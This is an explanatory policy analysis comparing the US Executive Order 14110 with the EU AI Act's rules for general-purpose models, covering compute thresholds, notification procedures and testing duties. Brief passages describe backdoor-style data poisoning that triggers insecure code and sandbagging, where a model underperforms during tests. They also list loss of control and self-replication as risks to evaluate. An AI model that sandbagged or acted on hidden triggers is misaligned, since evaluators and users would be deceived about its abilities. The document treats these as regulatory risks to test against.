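Companies often use a model themselves before they release it. GPT-4, for example, was available inside OpenAI for six months before its public release, according to OpenAI documentation cited in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025). A company might also keep a model private permanently and use it to help build the next one.

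The order's reporting duty depended on development, so a company that was training a large enough model, or showed an intent to, had to report it even if nobody outside the company would ever use it. The draft rule would also have required companies to give notice of training runs planned for the next six months.

The AI Act is less clear on whether it covers models that a developer uses only internally. Article 3 defines placing a model on the market as first supplying it for distribution or use on the EU market, and a company does not ordinarily "supply" a product to itself. In its *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, reads the Act as regulating only models placed on the EU market and excluding earlier research and prototyping.

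The Commission goes further in its guidelines and considers a model to be on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A model that ranks applicants for jobs at the developer's Dublin office would probably meet this test. A model that only writes code for AI experiments in California is a much harder case. Its developer could call the work research, and a regulator could answer that the company's commercial products depend on it.

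Pistillo gives arguments on both sides and concludes that the question remains open. Much depends on two exclusions in Article 2, one for models developed and used solely for scientific research and the other for research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. He also notes that the Code of Practice lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, so its drafters were considering a use that may take place entirely inside a company.

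If the company plans to release the model in Europe, the Commission considers it at least partly covered before release. The guidelines start the model's lifecycle at the main training run and require risk assessment throughout. This is somewhat hard to reconcile with Article 3(63), which excludes models used for research and development before release from the definition of a general-purpose AI model.

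### An open-weight model with systemic risk

The order's definition made no exception for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. If anything, its wording fit them well, since people who have the weights can modify the model and remove its safeguards without the developer's help. Section 4.6 separately required the Commerce Department to consult and report on models with widely available weights, but it did not exempt their developers from reporting under section 4.2.

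The AI Act exempts some open-source providers from the duties to prepare technical documentation, inform businesses that build on the model and appoint an authorized representative. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of their training data. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, whose providers have all the duties of both tiers.

To qualify for the open-source exemption, the provider of a less capable model must publish the model's weights and information on its architecture and use. The license must let people access, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. The Commission rejects licenses that allow only non-commercial use or require extra permission once a product passes a certain number of users. It accepts proportionate restrictions on uses that would seriously threaten safety, security or fundamental rights.

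### A fine-tuned version of another firm's model

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a smaller set of data, to change its behavior. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that fine-tunes a model becomes a new provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than one third of the computation that went into the original model.

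For example, suppose a bank fine-tunes a model that took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The bank would become a provider only if it used more than 10^25 FLOP for the fine-tuning, which is far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses. If the bank can neither find out nor estimate the original figure, the Commission instead sets the threshold at a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models.

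The rule of thumb for training computation, 6 × N × D, helps explain why the Commission chose a fraction instead of a fixed amount. Fine-tuning the same N weights on D′ tokens takes about 6 × N × D′ operations, so the fraction is:

(6 × N × D′) / (6 × N × D) = D′ / D

The size of the model cancels out, so the test is in effect whether the new training used more than a third as much data as the original training.

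According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, those who modify a model become providers only in exceptional circumstances. Their basic duties then cover only the modification; for example, they must document the new training data. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the modifier takes on the upper-tier duties.

The test's weakness is that a small amount of training can make a model much more dangerous, for example by removing its refusals to help with weapons. The Commission's reasoning implies that the original provider should foresee such small modifications in its own risk assessment. The Commission could also argue that a dangerous change is significant even if it takes little compute, since the one-third figure is only indicative. Neither the guidelines nor the Act settles this.

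The American order was also unclear about fine-tuned models, because it referred to any model "that was trained using" more than the threshold amount of computation. A fine-tuned copy of such a model arguably fits that description, even if fine-tuning was only a tiny part of its training. The BIS draft counted the computation used in a training run and expressly included fine-tuning as training. A company would therefore have had to notify BIS if its own fine-tuning run used more than 10^26 operations, but not merely because the original model's training had.

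### A small model with a dangerous skill

A model with five billion parameters would have been too small to meet the order's definition, even if it was excellent at finding and exploiting software flaws. It would not normally have come near the computing threshold either. The Secretary could have changed the technical conditions, but the definition would still have required tens of billions of parameters.

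The order set a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained primarily on biological sequences than for other models. These models can be useful for designing pathogens even if they lack general language abilities. BIS left them out of its draft rule and planned a separate survey for them.

Chapter V's two tiers cover only general-purpose models, so neither applies to a model that can only design proteins or find software flaws, however dangerous it is. If a small model has one of these abilities and a wide range of others, its provider has the basic duties. The upper tier can also apply below 10^25 FLOP if the model has high-impact capabilities or the Commission designates it as having equivalent capabilities or impact. It is unsettled whether a model qualifies for the upper tier if it excels at one dangerous task but is mediocre at most others.

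### A Chinese model offered in Europe

A Chinese company that offers a general-purpose model to European customers is its provider under the AI Act and has the same duties as a European or American company. In an interview reported in Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), EU digital commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that the Commission had sent binding requests for information to several Chinese firms, as well as to OpenAI and Anthropic.

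The American draft would not have covered a company formed under Chinese law that trained its model in China, even if millions of Americans used the model. It would have covered an American subsidiary that did the training. The government could also have learned about some Chinese models from American cloud companies. The order directed the Secretary to propose rules requiring these companies to report foreign customers that used their computers to train large models with potential for malicious cyber activity. The report would have included the customer's identity and the existence of the training run.

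A developer can also supply a model to another company outside the EU, which then builds it into a product and sells the product in the EU. In the Commission's view, the original developer is normally still the provider of the model. But if the developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded distribution and use in the EU, the company that brings the product to the EU becomes the provider. American developers can use the same exclusion to keep a model outside Chapter V. The order had no comparable exclusion and applied to their development work wherever they planned to sell the model.

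## The 10^26 and 10^25 computing thresholds

The order's main computing threshold was 10^26 operations, ten times the AI Act's 10^25 FLOP. A company above the order's threshold had to report to the federal government, and the order set out no procedure for showing that a particular model was harmless. A provider above the AI Act's threshold must notify the Commission, and the law presumes that its model belongs in the upper tier, though the provider can try to rebut that presumption.

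### Four figures and their effects

The order and the Commission's guidelines also each set a threshold of 10^23, but the two thresholds are unrelated.

| Threshold | Where it appears | Effect of exceeding it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | Order, section 4.2(b) | Duty to report |
| 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Order, section 4.2(b) | Duty to report |
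| 10^25 FLOP | AI Act, Article 51(2) | Duty to notify, and a presumption that the upper-tier duties apply |
| 10^23 FLOP, for models that generate language, images or video | Commission guidelines | Non-binding sign that a model is general-purpose |

The order's computing thresholds were temporary. According to the Federal Register, the Secretary of Commerce was to consult the secretaries of state, defense and energy and the director of national intelligence before replacing them. Commerce never finished the replacements, so the temporary thresholds remained in effect as long as the order did.

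The Commission's 10^23 indicator is unrelated to systemic risk. The figure was 10^22 in the draft guidelines, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final versions. The Commission raised it because the models below 10^23 in its first set of examples came from academic groups and research non-profits, and it did not consider those models typical of what the Act should cover.

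Neither the order nor the Act explains its main figure, but both figures date from late 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was the obvious reference point. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI training, estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train and treats it as known to have exceeded 10^25. The European threshold therefore covered the leading model of the day, whereas the American one was about five times GPT-4's total and mainly concerned models that companies had yet to build.

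### Notification and rebuttal in the EU

The European Commission's *Article 52*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after its model passes the threshold or it becomes known that the model will pass it.

A provider usually knows before training begins whether its model will cross the threshold, because it has to reserve the chips. In its guidelines, the European Commission therefore expects providers to estimate training compute before the large pre-training run, which gives a model its general abilities. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the provider must notify the Commission. Otherwise, it must keep monitoring the total, since later training could take the model past the threshold. The notification must state the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and explain how the provider reached it.

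The provider can also argue that its model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks. These arguments must be "sufficiently substantiated" and accompany the notification, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*.

Suppose a company uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model that turns out to be mediocre. To contest the presumption, it could send the Commission the model's benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is still under way, along with details of its architecture and training data. The Commission would compare the model with the most advanced ones at that time and consider how far its training compute exceeded the threshold. The company must produce the evidence, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question.

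A provider can't rebut the presumption by pointing to safeguards. In the Commission's view, a highly capable model with good filters still poses systemic risks, and the filters are part of how the provider manages them. Safeguards also didn't exempt a model from the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model.

Before rejecting a provider's arguments, the Commission must send it a draft decision, hear its response and let it see the file. The upper-tier duties apply in the meantime. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can also designate the model later.

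This procedure works less well for a model that was among the best at first but has since fallen behind. If the Commission designated the model, its provider can ask for a reassessment after six months. The guidelines describe no similar procedure for a model that entered the upper tier through the presumption.

### Estimating the total

For many language models, a provider can use the rule of thumb for training computation, which the Commission writes as:

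C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so doubling either one doubles the total.

The Commission's examples show that a model's size alone is a poor guide to how much computation its training took. A model with 600 million parameters, trained on 36 trillion tokens, took about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Another with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on only 3.3 trillion tokens, took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Only the smaller model exceeds the 10^23 indicator.

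The formula assumes a "dense" model, which uses all its parameters for every token. Many recent models instead use a "mixture of experts", in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion per token, and its developer reported 14.8 trillion training tokens. With the parameters it actually uses, the estimate is:

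6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

With all 671 billion, the answer would be about 6 × 10^25, on the wrong side of the EU threshold.

A provider can also start from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The Commission applies this to an image model that took 200,000 chip-hours. It assumes a peak speed of 3 × 10^14 operations per second and 50 percent use:

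200,000 × 3,600 × (3 × 10^14) × 0.5 ≈ 10^23 FLOP

The Commission accepts any method that the provider believes to be accurate to within 30 percent of its estimate. A provider that estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have used as much as 1.04 × 10^25, which is enough to trigger the presumption.

### Three models compared

The results below concern the computing thresholds only, and the American column describes the position while the order was in force.

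| Model | Training total | Order | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens | 3.8 × 10^25 | Below | Above 10^25 |
| Language model, one trillion parameters, 33 trillion tokens | 2 × 10^26 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^25 |
| DNA model, 10 billion parameters, 8.3 trillion tokens | 5 × 10^23 | Above 10^23 for biology | Below 10^25 |

The 405-billion-parameter model has the same dimensions as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024. Its training computation is almost four times the European threshold but less than two-fifths of the American one. Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act.

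The company would have had to report the trillion-parameter model to BIS under the order, and would have to notify the Commission of it under the Act. It could still try to rebut the European presumption, but the model's total is 20 times the EU threshold, and the Commission considers how far a model exceeds it.

The DNA model's training compute is five times the order's biological threshold. It also exceeds the 10^23 FLOP threshold in the Commission's guidelines, but the model can't generate language, images or video, so the guidelines indicate that it is not a general-purpose model and that its provider has no duties under Chapter V. The order's biological threshold was low enough to cover existing models such as ESM3, a protein model that the American company EvolutionaryScale trained with about 10^24 FLOP and released in June 2024.

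### What counts toward the total

The order referred to "integer or floating-point operations", whereas the Act refers only to floating-point operations. Developers sometimes speed up training by using less precise numbers, including integers. Under the Act, the Commission counts every floating-point operation equally, whatever its precision, but the Act, read literally, would not count training in integer arithmetic.

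AI chips spend most of their time on multiply-accumulates, in which they multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. Counting each as two operations instead of one could double a company's total operation count. In its September 2024 draft rule in the Federal Register, BIS said that each should count as two, consistent with industry convention. The Commission's formula follows the same convention, since its factor of six includes one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each prediction.

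The AI Act counts the cumulative computing power used across training stages, including fine-tuning before release. The order referred to the computing power used to train a model, which could also mean all stages together, but the BIS draft set its threshold for a "training run". If a company used 7 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 5 × 10^25 for fine-tuning, the total would be 1.2 × 10^26, but neither stage alone would exceed 10^26. BIS defined a training run as any process by which a model learns from data, so it could have argued that the two stages were a single run, but the draft did not make this clear.

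Synthetic data, meaning training material that another model has generated, can also make a difference in the EU. If the data is not public, the Commission counts the computation used to generate it, including samples that the provider later discards. For example, a provider might train a 50-billion-parameter model on ten trillion tokens, which takes 3 × 10^24 FLOP. If a 400-billion-parameter model generated all those tokens for the provider, at two operations per parameter per token, that would add:

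2 × (400 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) = 8 × 10^24 FLOP

The total of 1.1 × 10^25 exceeds the threshold, although the training itself used less than a third of it. Neither the order nor the BIS draft addressed synthetic data.

The Commission excludes computation for safety tests, failed experiments and reward models, which score another model's answers during training. It also excludes computation used to train a "parent" model for distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs. For the 10^23 indicator, it counts only computation that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters, so generating synthetic data would not add to that total.

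### How many models exceed the thresholds

In September 2024, BIS wrote that the order's threshold exceeded the computing used to train all or virtually all models in use, citing a study that Epoch AI had published that April. BIS's estimate of zero to 15 companies combined the thresholds for models and computing clusters, so it does not show how many companies were training models above 10^26.

By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. It also estimated that xAI's Grok 3 exceeded 10^26. Grok 3 came out in February 2025, a month after President Trump revoked the order. The American threshold may therefore not have covered any language model that was publicly available while the order was in force, although the reporting duty also applied to training in progress.

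These counts are estimates, since many developers do not publish how much computation they used in training. Epoch AI identified candidates by looking for models that scored at least as well on tests as the weakest models known to have used more than 10^25 FLOP. This method can miss a model that used a lot of computation but performed badly.

Many more models exceed the Commission's 10^23 indicator for general-purpose models. The Stack, a technology news site, reported in July 2025 that Epoch AI had found at least 201 models at that level and another 126 that might have reached it.

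Forecasters expect the higher thresholds to catch many more models as well. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization, estimates that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that between 45 and 148 will exceed 10^26. Epoch AI projects that the number above 10^26 will grow from about ten by 2026 to more than 200 by 2030. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, an April 2026 article for the regulatory news service MLex, Bertuzzi wrote that tens of models were expected to pass the European threshold in the coming months.

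### The case for measuring computation

Training computation appeals to regulators partly because a developer can estimate it before there is a model to test. The European Commission adds that it combines the model's size and the amount of training data in one number, so the rules don't need a separate threshold for each. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler defend using computation as a first filter to find models that deserve a closer look, but they don't think it should determine by itself which safety measures a developer must take.

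The argument for these thresholds depends on three claims: that developers can measure computation early, that computation tracks a model's capability, and that only well-funded companies use enough of it to be affected.

The claim about measurement holds up fairly well for pre-training, which companies plan long in advance, but it is weaker for later stages. Many developers now improve a pre-trained model through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and software rewards successful attempts. Each attempt takes computation, and the developer may not decide whether to continue until it sees the results. A company can still add up its chip-hours afterward, but an estimate made before training may be far too low.

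Cost is becoming a less reliable limit on which developers can reach the thresholds. If an Nvidia H100 chip costs $2 an hour and runs at 40 percent of its peak speed, reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP takes about seven million chip-hours and costs $14 million. This excludes salaries, failed experiments and data, but companies much smaller than Google can afford it. Under the same assumptions, 10^26 FLOP costs $140 million, so the American threshold was more clearly confined to the richest developers.

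The link between computation and capability is the most disputed part of the case for the thresholds. Epoch AI finds that models trained with more computation tend to do better on benchmarks, and calls training computation a useful proxy for capability. The proxy works well for comparing models whose training computation differs by a factor of a thousand, but it is much less reliable for models near a threshold.

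*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that better training methods halved the computation needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that rate continued, a company could match a 10^25 FLOP model of December 2023 with only about 5 × 10^23 FLOP by October 2026. That figure is speculative, but a fixed threshold clearly misses more and more models of the same ability as methods improve. DeepSeek-V3 was competitive with leading models at its release, though it was trained with about a third of the computation that triggers the European presumption.

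Through distillation, a small model can acquire some of a large model's abilities with little computing, and the Commission does not count the computing used to train the large model toward the small model's total. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) lists distillation, efficiency and reinforcement learning among the developments that undermine computing thresholds.

Epoch AI estimates in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* (2025) that OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was newer and generally more capable. The likely reason is that OpenAI put more effort into reinforcement learning on a smaller model instead of enlarging the pre-training run. A compute threshold between the two models' totals would therefore have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5. Epoch AI did not expect this reversal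 to last.

A model can often solve harder problems if it works through more steps before answering. Neither threshold includes the computation this takes each time someone uses the model. Two companies could run the same model and get very different performance from it, depending on how much computation they use for each answer.

Hooker (2024) concludes in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the existing thresholds are shortsighted and likely to fail, because the relationship between computation and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Carey (2025) makes a related criticism of the EU's upper tier, arguing in *Regulating Uncertainty* that "systemic risk" is less a concrete threshold than a stand-in for what regulators don't know about general-purpose AI models.

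The importance of these criticisms depends on the consequences of misclassifying a model. An American developer with a harmless model above 10^26 would have had to complete some paperwork, while a European provider with one above 10^25 has heavier duties until the Commission accepts its arguments for rebutting the presumption. Hooker's criticism is therefore stronger against the EU figure in this respect.

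Missing a dangerous model is a bigger problem, and the AI Act addresses it better, at least in its text. The Act's upper tier covers any model with high-impact capabilities, however much compute was used to train it, and the Commission can designate others. The order let the Secretary of Commerce change the technical conditions but included no procedure for adding a single model.

In practice, the EU's safeguard depends on the Commission finding the model. The Commission says in its guidelines that only the computing thresholds, including the one for modified models, trigger the duty to notify until it adopts other criteria. A provider whose model matched the best on the market with only 8 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have the upper-tier duties without having to tell the Commission about it. In February 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*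 that an internal Commission document gave low priority to further rules on the criteria for designating models. The Commission says it has also had its Joint Research Centre, an in-house scientific service, study how to classify models.

### Raising or lowering the thresholds

As the largest training runs grow, a fixed threshold catches more models that are no longer among the best. That is a reason to raise the threshold, but improvements in training methods are a reason to lower it, because they reduce the computation needed to build a dangerous model.

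Whether to raise or lower a threshold over time depends on its purpose. The AI Act defines its upper tier by comparison with the most advanced models, so advances by the leading developers are a reason to raise the Act's figure. The order's definition made no such comparison, so improvements in training methods were a reason to lower the order's figure. But BIS expected updates to limit the number of additional companies affected, which suggests that it was considering raising the threshold.

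A regulator could also set the threshold as a fraction of the largest training run to date. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* finds that such a threshold would cover a fairly stable number of models, about 14 to 16 a year between 2025 and 2028. But a developer would then need to know how much compute its competitors had used for training, which is often secret.

Under the order, the Secretary of Commerce could update the technical conditions without a vote in Congress. In its draft, BIS kept the 10^26 threshold for models and asked for comments on it. The threshold would have become part of a regulation, so changing it later would normally have required another round of public comment.

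Article 51 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission does this through a delegated act, which changes part of a law under a power granted by that law. Parliament and the Council do not have to pass new legislation, but either can block the act by objecting within three months, a period they can extend by another three. The Commission can also add indicators, such as benchmark results.

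France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, July 2025). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, known for warning about the dangers of advanced AI, also supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief member states in September 2025 and preferred to keep the revision separate from its wider simplification of EU digital law.

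LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026. In April, Bertuzzi wrote that the Commission had not committed to changing the threshold, although experts and governments had urged it to. The amending regulation of July 2026 left the Article 51 threshold at 10^25.

The European Commission's website describes the threshold as "currently under review", but the Commission does not appear to have published a proposed replacement as of early October 2026. If it raised the threshold to 10^26, the presumption would no longer cover the 405-billion-parameter model in the table above, and the EU would be using the figure that the United States abandoned in January 2025.

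## What developers had to report, test and fix

Under Executive Order 14110, a company that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations had to give the federal government information about the model. The AI Act requires information from providers of models with systemic risk too, but those providers must also test their models, reduce the risks and protect the models from attackers.

Section 4.2 of the order contained only duties to inform, which a company could meet with an honest report, however alarming its contents. A duty to act would have required the company to do something about the model, such as running a test or fixing a weakness.

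The table matches each item in section 4.2 with the closest duty for models with systemic risk in Chapter V of the AI Act.

| Subject | Order: what companies had to report | AI Act: what providers must do |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Current and planned training, and its protection | Keep technical documentation (Annex XI) and hand it over on request |
| Model weights | Who owned and held them, and how the company protected them | Ensure adequate cybersecurity (Article 55(1)(d)) |
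| Testing | Results of red-team tests | Evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (Article 55(1)(a)) |
| Mitigation | Any measures the company had taken | Assess and mitigate systemic risks (Article 55(1)(b)) |
| Large computing clusters | Existence, location and computing power | No equivalent |
| Foreign cloud customers | Customer's identity and the training run, under a planned rule | No equivalent |

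### Training plans and technical documentation

According to the Federal Register, companies had to report their current and planned training activities and how they protected the training process against "sophisticated threats". The concern was tampering more than theft. For instance, an attacker who adds poisoned examples to the training data might teach a model to write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears.

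The closest European duty is to prepare technical documentation, which must contain at least the information in Annex XI, according to the European Commission's *Article 53*. As legislators adopted it in 2024, the annex covers:

- the model's intended tasks, architecture, number of parameters and license
- the training methods, main design choices and data
- the computing resources and time that training took
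- known or estimated energy consumption

Providers of models with systemic risk must also describe their evaluations and the results in detail. Where applicable, they must describe their adversarial testing and any changes they made to the model, such as fine-tuning.

Annex XI requires far more technical detail than the order specified, but the documentation covers a model that already exists, and the provider keeps it until an official asks for it. The order required American companies to report their plans "on an ongoing basis", which gave officials more advance information about future models. The EU gets some warning too, because a provider must notify the Commission once it knows that a model will exceed 10^25 FLOP.

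### Custody and security of the weights

Both governments addressed model weights because anyone who copies them has the model. The order required companies to report who owned the weights and who possessed them, which may be different companies if the developer stores the weights with a cloud provider. Companies also had to describe their physical and digital security, but one with poor security could comply by describing it accurately.

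Article 55(1)(d) of the AI Act requires an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, so poor security is itself a breach, even if the provider has trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024), a chart by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists this duty separately from risk mitigation.

The Act does not define "adequate", and it does not require providers to tell the AI Office who holds copies of the weights. An official tracing a leaked model would have had more information under the order.

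### Test results without a duty to test

Companies also had to report how their models performed in red-team testing based on guidance from NIST, the federal standards body. Until that guidance existed, they had to report the results of any red-team testing they had conducted in four areas:

- lowering the barrier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons
- discovering software vulnerabilities and developing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of them
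- using software or tools to influence real or virtual events
- self-replication or propagation

The list of four interim areas was narrower than the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, which also mentioned chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. NIST published a draft on the misuse of such models in July 2024 and revised it in January 2025, but did not finish it before President Trump revoked the order. The interim areas therefore probably applied for the whole time the order was in force.

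The order called for the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" but did not require a company to run any of these tests. A company that had conducted none therefore had nothing to report under this heading.

The order probably would not have made testing compulsory, even once NIST finished its guidance. The guidance's stated purpose was to "enable" developers to test. The order's legal basis, section 705 of the Defense Production Act, is a power to gather information and does not mention making a company carry out a safety test. The argument for compulsory testing is that, once the guidance was finished, the order called for a model's results in relevant tests as though the tests had taken place.

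The order also set no minimum standard for test results, so a developer could comply by reporting them even if its model did badly in every test. A company had to describe any measures it had taken to meet "safety objectives", but the order did not define those objectives or require any measures.

Article 55(1)(a) of the AI Act makes the tests themselves compulsory. Providers must use standardized protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and document their adversarial tests. Article 55(1)(b) also requires them to assess and mitigate systemic risks, including risks from the model's development.

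The AI Act sets no numerical pass mark either. Article 55 does not specify how much risk may remain after mitigation, so a provider and the AI Office could agree on the test results and still disagree about whether the provider had done enough.

### Computing clusters and foreign cloud customers

Under the order, anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report it, including companies that had never trained a model. The interim definition covered machines in a single data center, linked by network connections faster than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for AI training.

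Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, one of the less precise formats that developers use to save time. At that speed, a cluster would have needed about 50,000 chips to reach the threshold:

10^20 / (2 × 10^15) = 50,000

In its September 2024 draft rule, BIS proposed raising the network speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second and dropping the condition that the machines be in one data center. It also excluded sparsity, a feature that lets a chip skip some multiplications by zero, from the calculation of computing speed. Manufacturers often advertise speeds with sparsity, which are twice as high. If those speeds had counted, about 25,000 H100s would have been enough to reach the computing threshold.

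Unlike the Order, Chapter V of the AI Act has no duty to report large computing clusters. It applies to providers of models, so a company that owns a huge data center but supplies no model has nothing to report under it. The rules overlap slightly, since Annex XI covers the computing resources used to train a model and Article 55 covers the security of its infrastructure. But neither requires anyone to tell the AI Office about a new cluster that has not yet been used to train a model.

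The rules on foreign cloud customers had a different legal basis from the rest of section 4.2. They relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives the president powers over foreign transactions during a declared national emergency. The emergency here concerned malicious cyber activity. Until the Secretary of Commerce set another test, the rules covered a training run if it needed more than 10^26 operations and took place on a cluster above the size threshold.

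Foreign resellers were a loophole because foreign customers could rent American computing power through them. The order therefore directed the Secretary to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to cut off foreign resellers that did not report such training runs. The resellers would also have had to verify their foreign customers' identities and record their payment details and IP addresses. The Commerce Department proposed rules in January 2024 but had not finished them when Trump revoked the order.

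Chapter V does not require cloud companies to report what their customers train. If a foreign developer rented a European data center to train a model it never intended to offer in the EU, the AI Office would not normally learn of it.

### The procedure BIS proposed

The BIS draft would have turned the order's reporting duties for models and clusters into a quarterly routine. As the Federal Register sets it out, the procedure had four steps:

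1. By the 15th of January, April, July and October, a company emails BIS a notice of any training runs or clusters above the thresholds, including those it plans for the next six months.
2. BIS sends questions, and the company has 30 days to answer them.
3. If a notice or answer is incomplete, BIS tells the company, which has 14 days to submit a corrected version.
4. If BIS wants an answer clarified, the company has seven days to respond and can ask for more time.

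For example, a company planning a training run for September would have mentioned it in its April notice. If BIS had sent questions on 1 May, the answers would have been due on 31 May, about three months before training began. A company that no longer had relevant activities would have had to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters before it could stop.

BIS's questions would have covered training, weights and red-team results, as well as "other information pertaining to the safety and reliability" of the models or to national security. BIS said section 4.2(a)(i) of the order required this last item, but the order's list ends with the red-team results. The addition would have let BIS ask a company whether it had tested for a particular danger and, if not, why.

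Section 705 prohibits publishing such answers unless the president determines that withholding them is contrary to the national defense. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and invited comments on how to collect and store it.

BIS estimated that reporting would take all new respondents together 5,000 hours a year. It thought the thresholds at the time covered at most 15 companies. Split evenly among 15, the total comes to about 333 hours each, or about two months' work for one employee.

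### The Code's framework and list of risks

Article 55 is brief, and most of the detail on how to comply is in the Code of Practice's Safety and Security chapter. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, calls the chapter "the clearest articulation to date" of how the EU expects developers to test and secure the most advanced models.

The chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets out ten commitments and states that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act. A signatory could therefore, in principle, follow the Code faithfully and still breach Article 55.

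A signatory first writes a framework describing how it manages systemic risk across its models. The framework must set out tiers of risk and the precautions the company will take when a model reaches each one. The company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. If governments or other outsiders influence the company's decisions to go ahead with a model, it must explain how.

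The company must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission of a model, and at least two weeks before placing it on the market. The AI Office must have access to an unredacted copy within five business days of approval. The company then reviews the framework at least once a year.

Next, the company identifies the model's risks. It uses the types of harm in the Act's definition of systemic risk to list what could go wrong, and decides which of these risks are systemic. It must always include four risks: loss of control, cyber offense, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear incidents.

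A signatory can't skip any of these four risks, even if it finds one implausible. For each risk, it develops scenarios of how the harm could come about. Under the order, a company that tested only for software vulnerabilities could report those results and leave the other areas blank.

### Evaluations and external evaluators

Signatories must then evaluate the model with methods that are at least state of the art. These can include sets of questions, red-team tests and "uplift" studies, which measure how much better people perform a task with the model's help. The evaluation must also include open-ended testing, because a fixed set of questions can reveal only the dangers that someone thought to ask about.

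A test can easily underestimate a model's abilities if the testers write poor prompts or don't give it tools that real users would have. Samwald and colleagues therefore require testers to at least match the skill of the people who might misuse the model. Testers must also minimize the risk of sandbagging, in which a model performs below its ability during a test.

The testing team should have access, as appropriate, to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The chapter gives at least 20 business days as a suitable testing period for most risks and methods. Five people working eight-hour days for 20 days would spend 800 hours on a single evaluation, which is 16 percent of the time BIS estimated all companies together would spend on their reports each year.

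Qualified independent evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. The company can skip this step if it searched early for evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, but could not appoint anyone suitable. It can also skip it if the model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model, which roughly means that it scores no higher on relevant benchmarks and creates no materially different danger.

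A model that was on the market before the chapter was published can serve as a reference model, even if it never went through the Code's process. There must be no reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable, and the company must know enough about how it works. Still, this exception lets companies skip outside testing for some new models because they resemble an old model that was never tested by outsiders.

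External testing continues after release. A signatory must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to a model's most capable released version and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer. The signatory must not retaliate against evaluators who act responsibly, and it can't normally delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. Section 4.2 of the order contained nothing on external evaluators.

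### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

After the tests, the company compares the results with the tiers in its framework. It must define the tiers by measurable capabilities and include at least one tier that the model has not reached. It must also leave a safety margin, since the tests may have missed something and users may find ways around the safeguards.

The company may go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again. This commitment differs most from the order, under which a company had to give the government the same report whether or not it considered its model safe.

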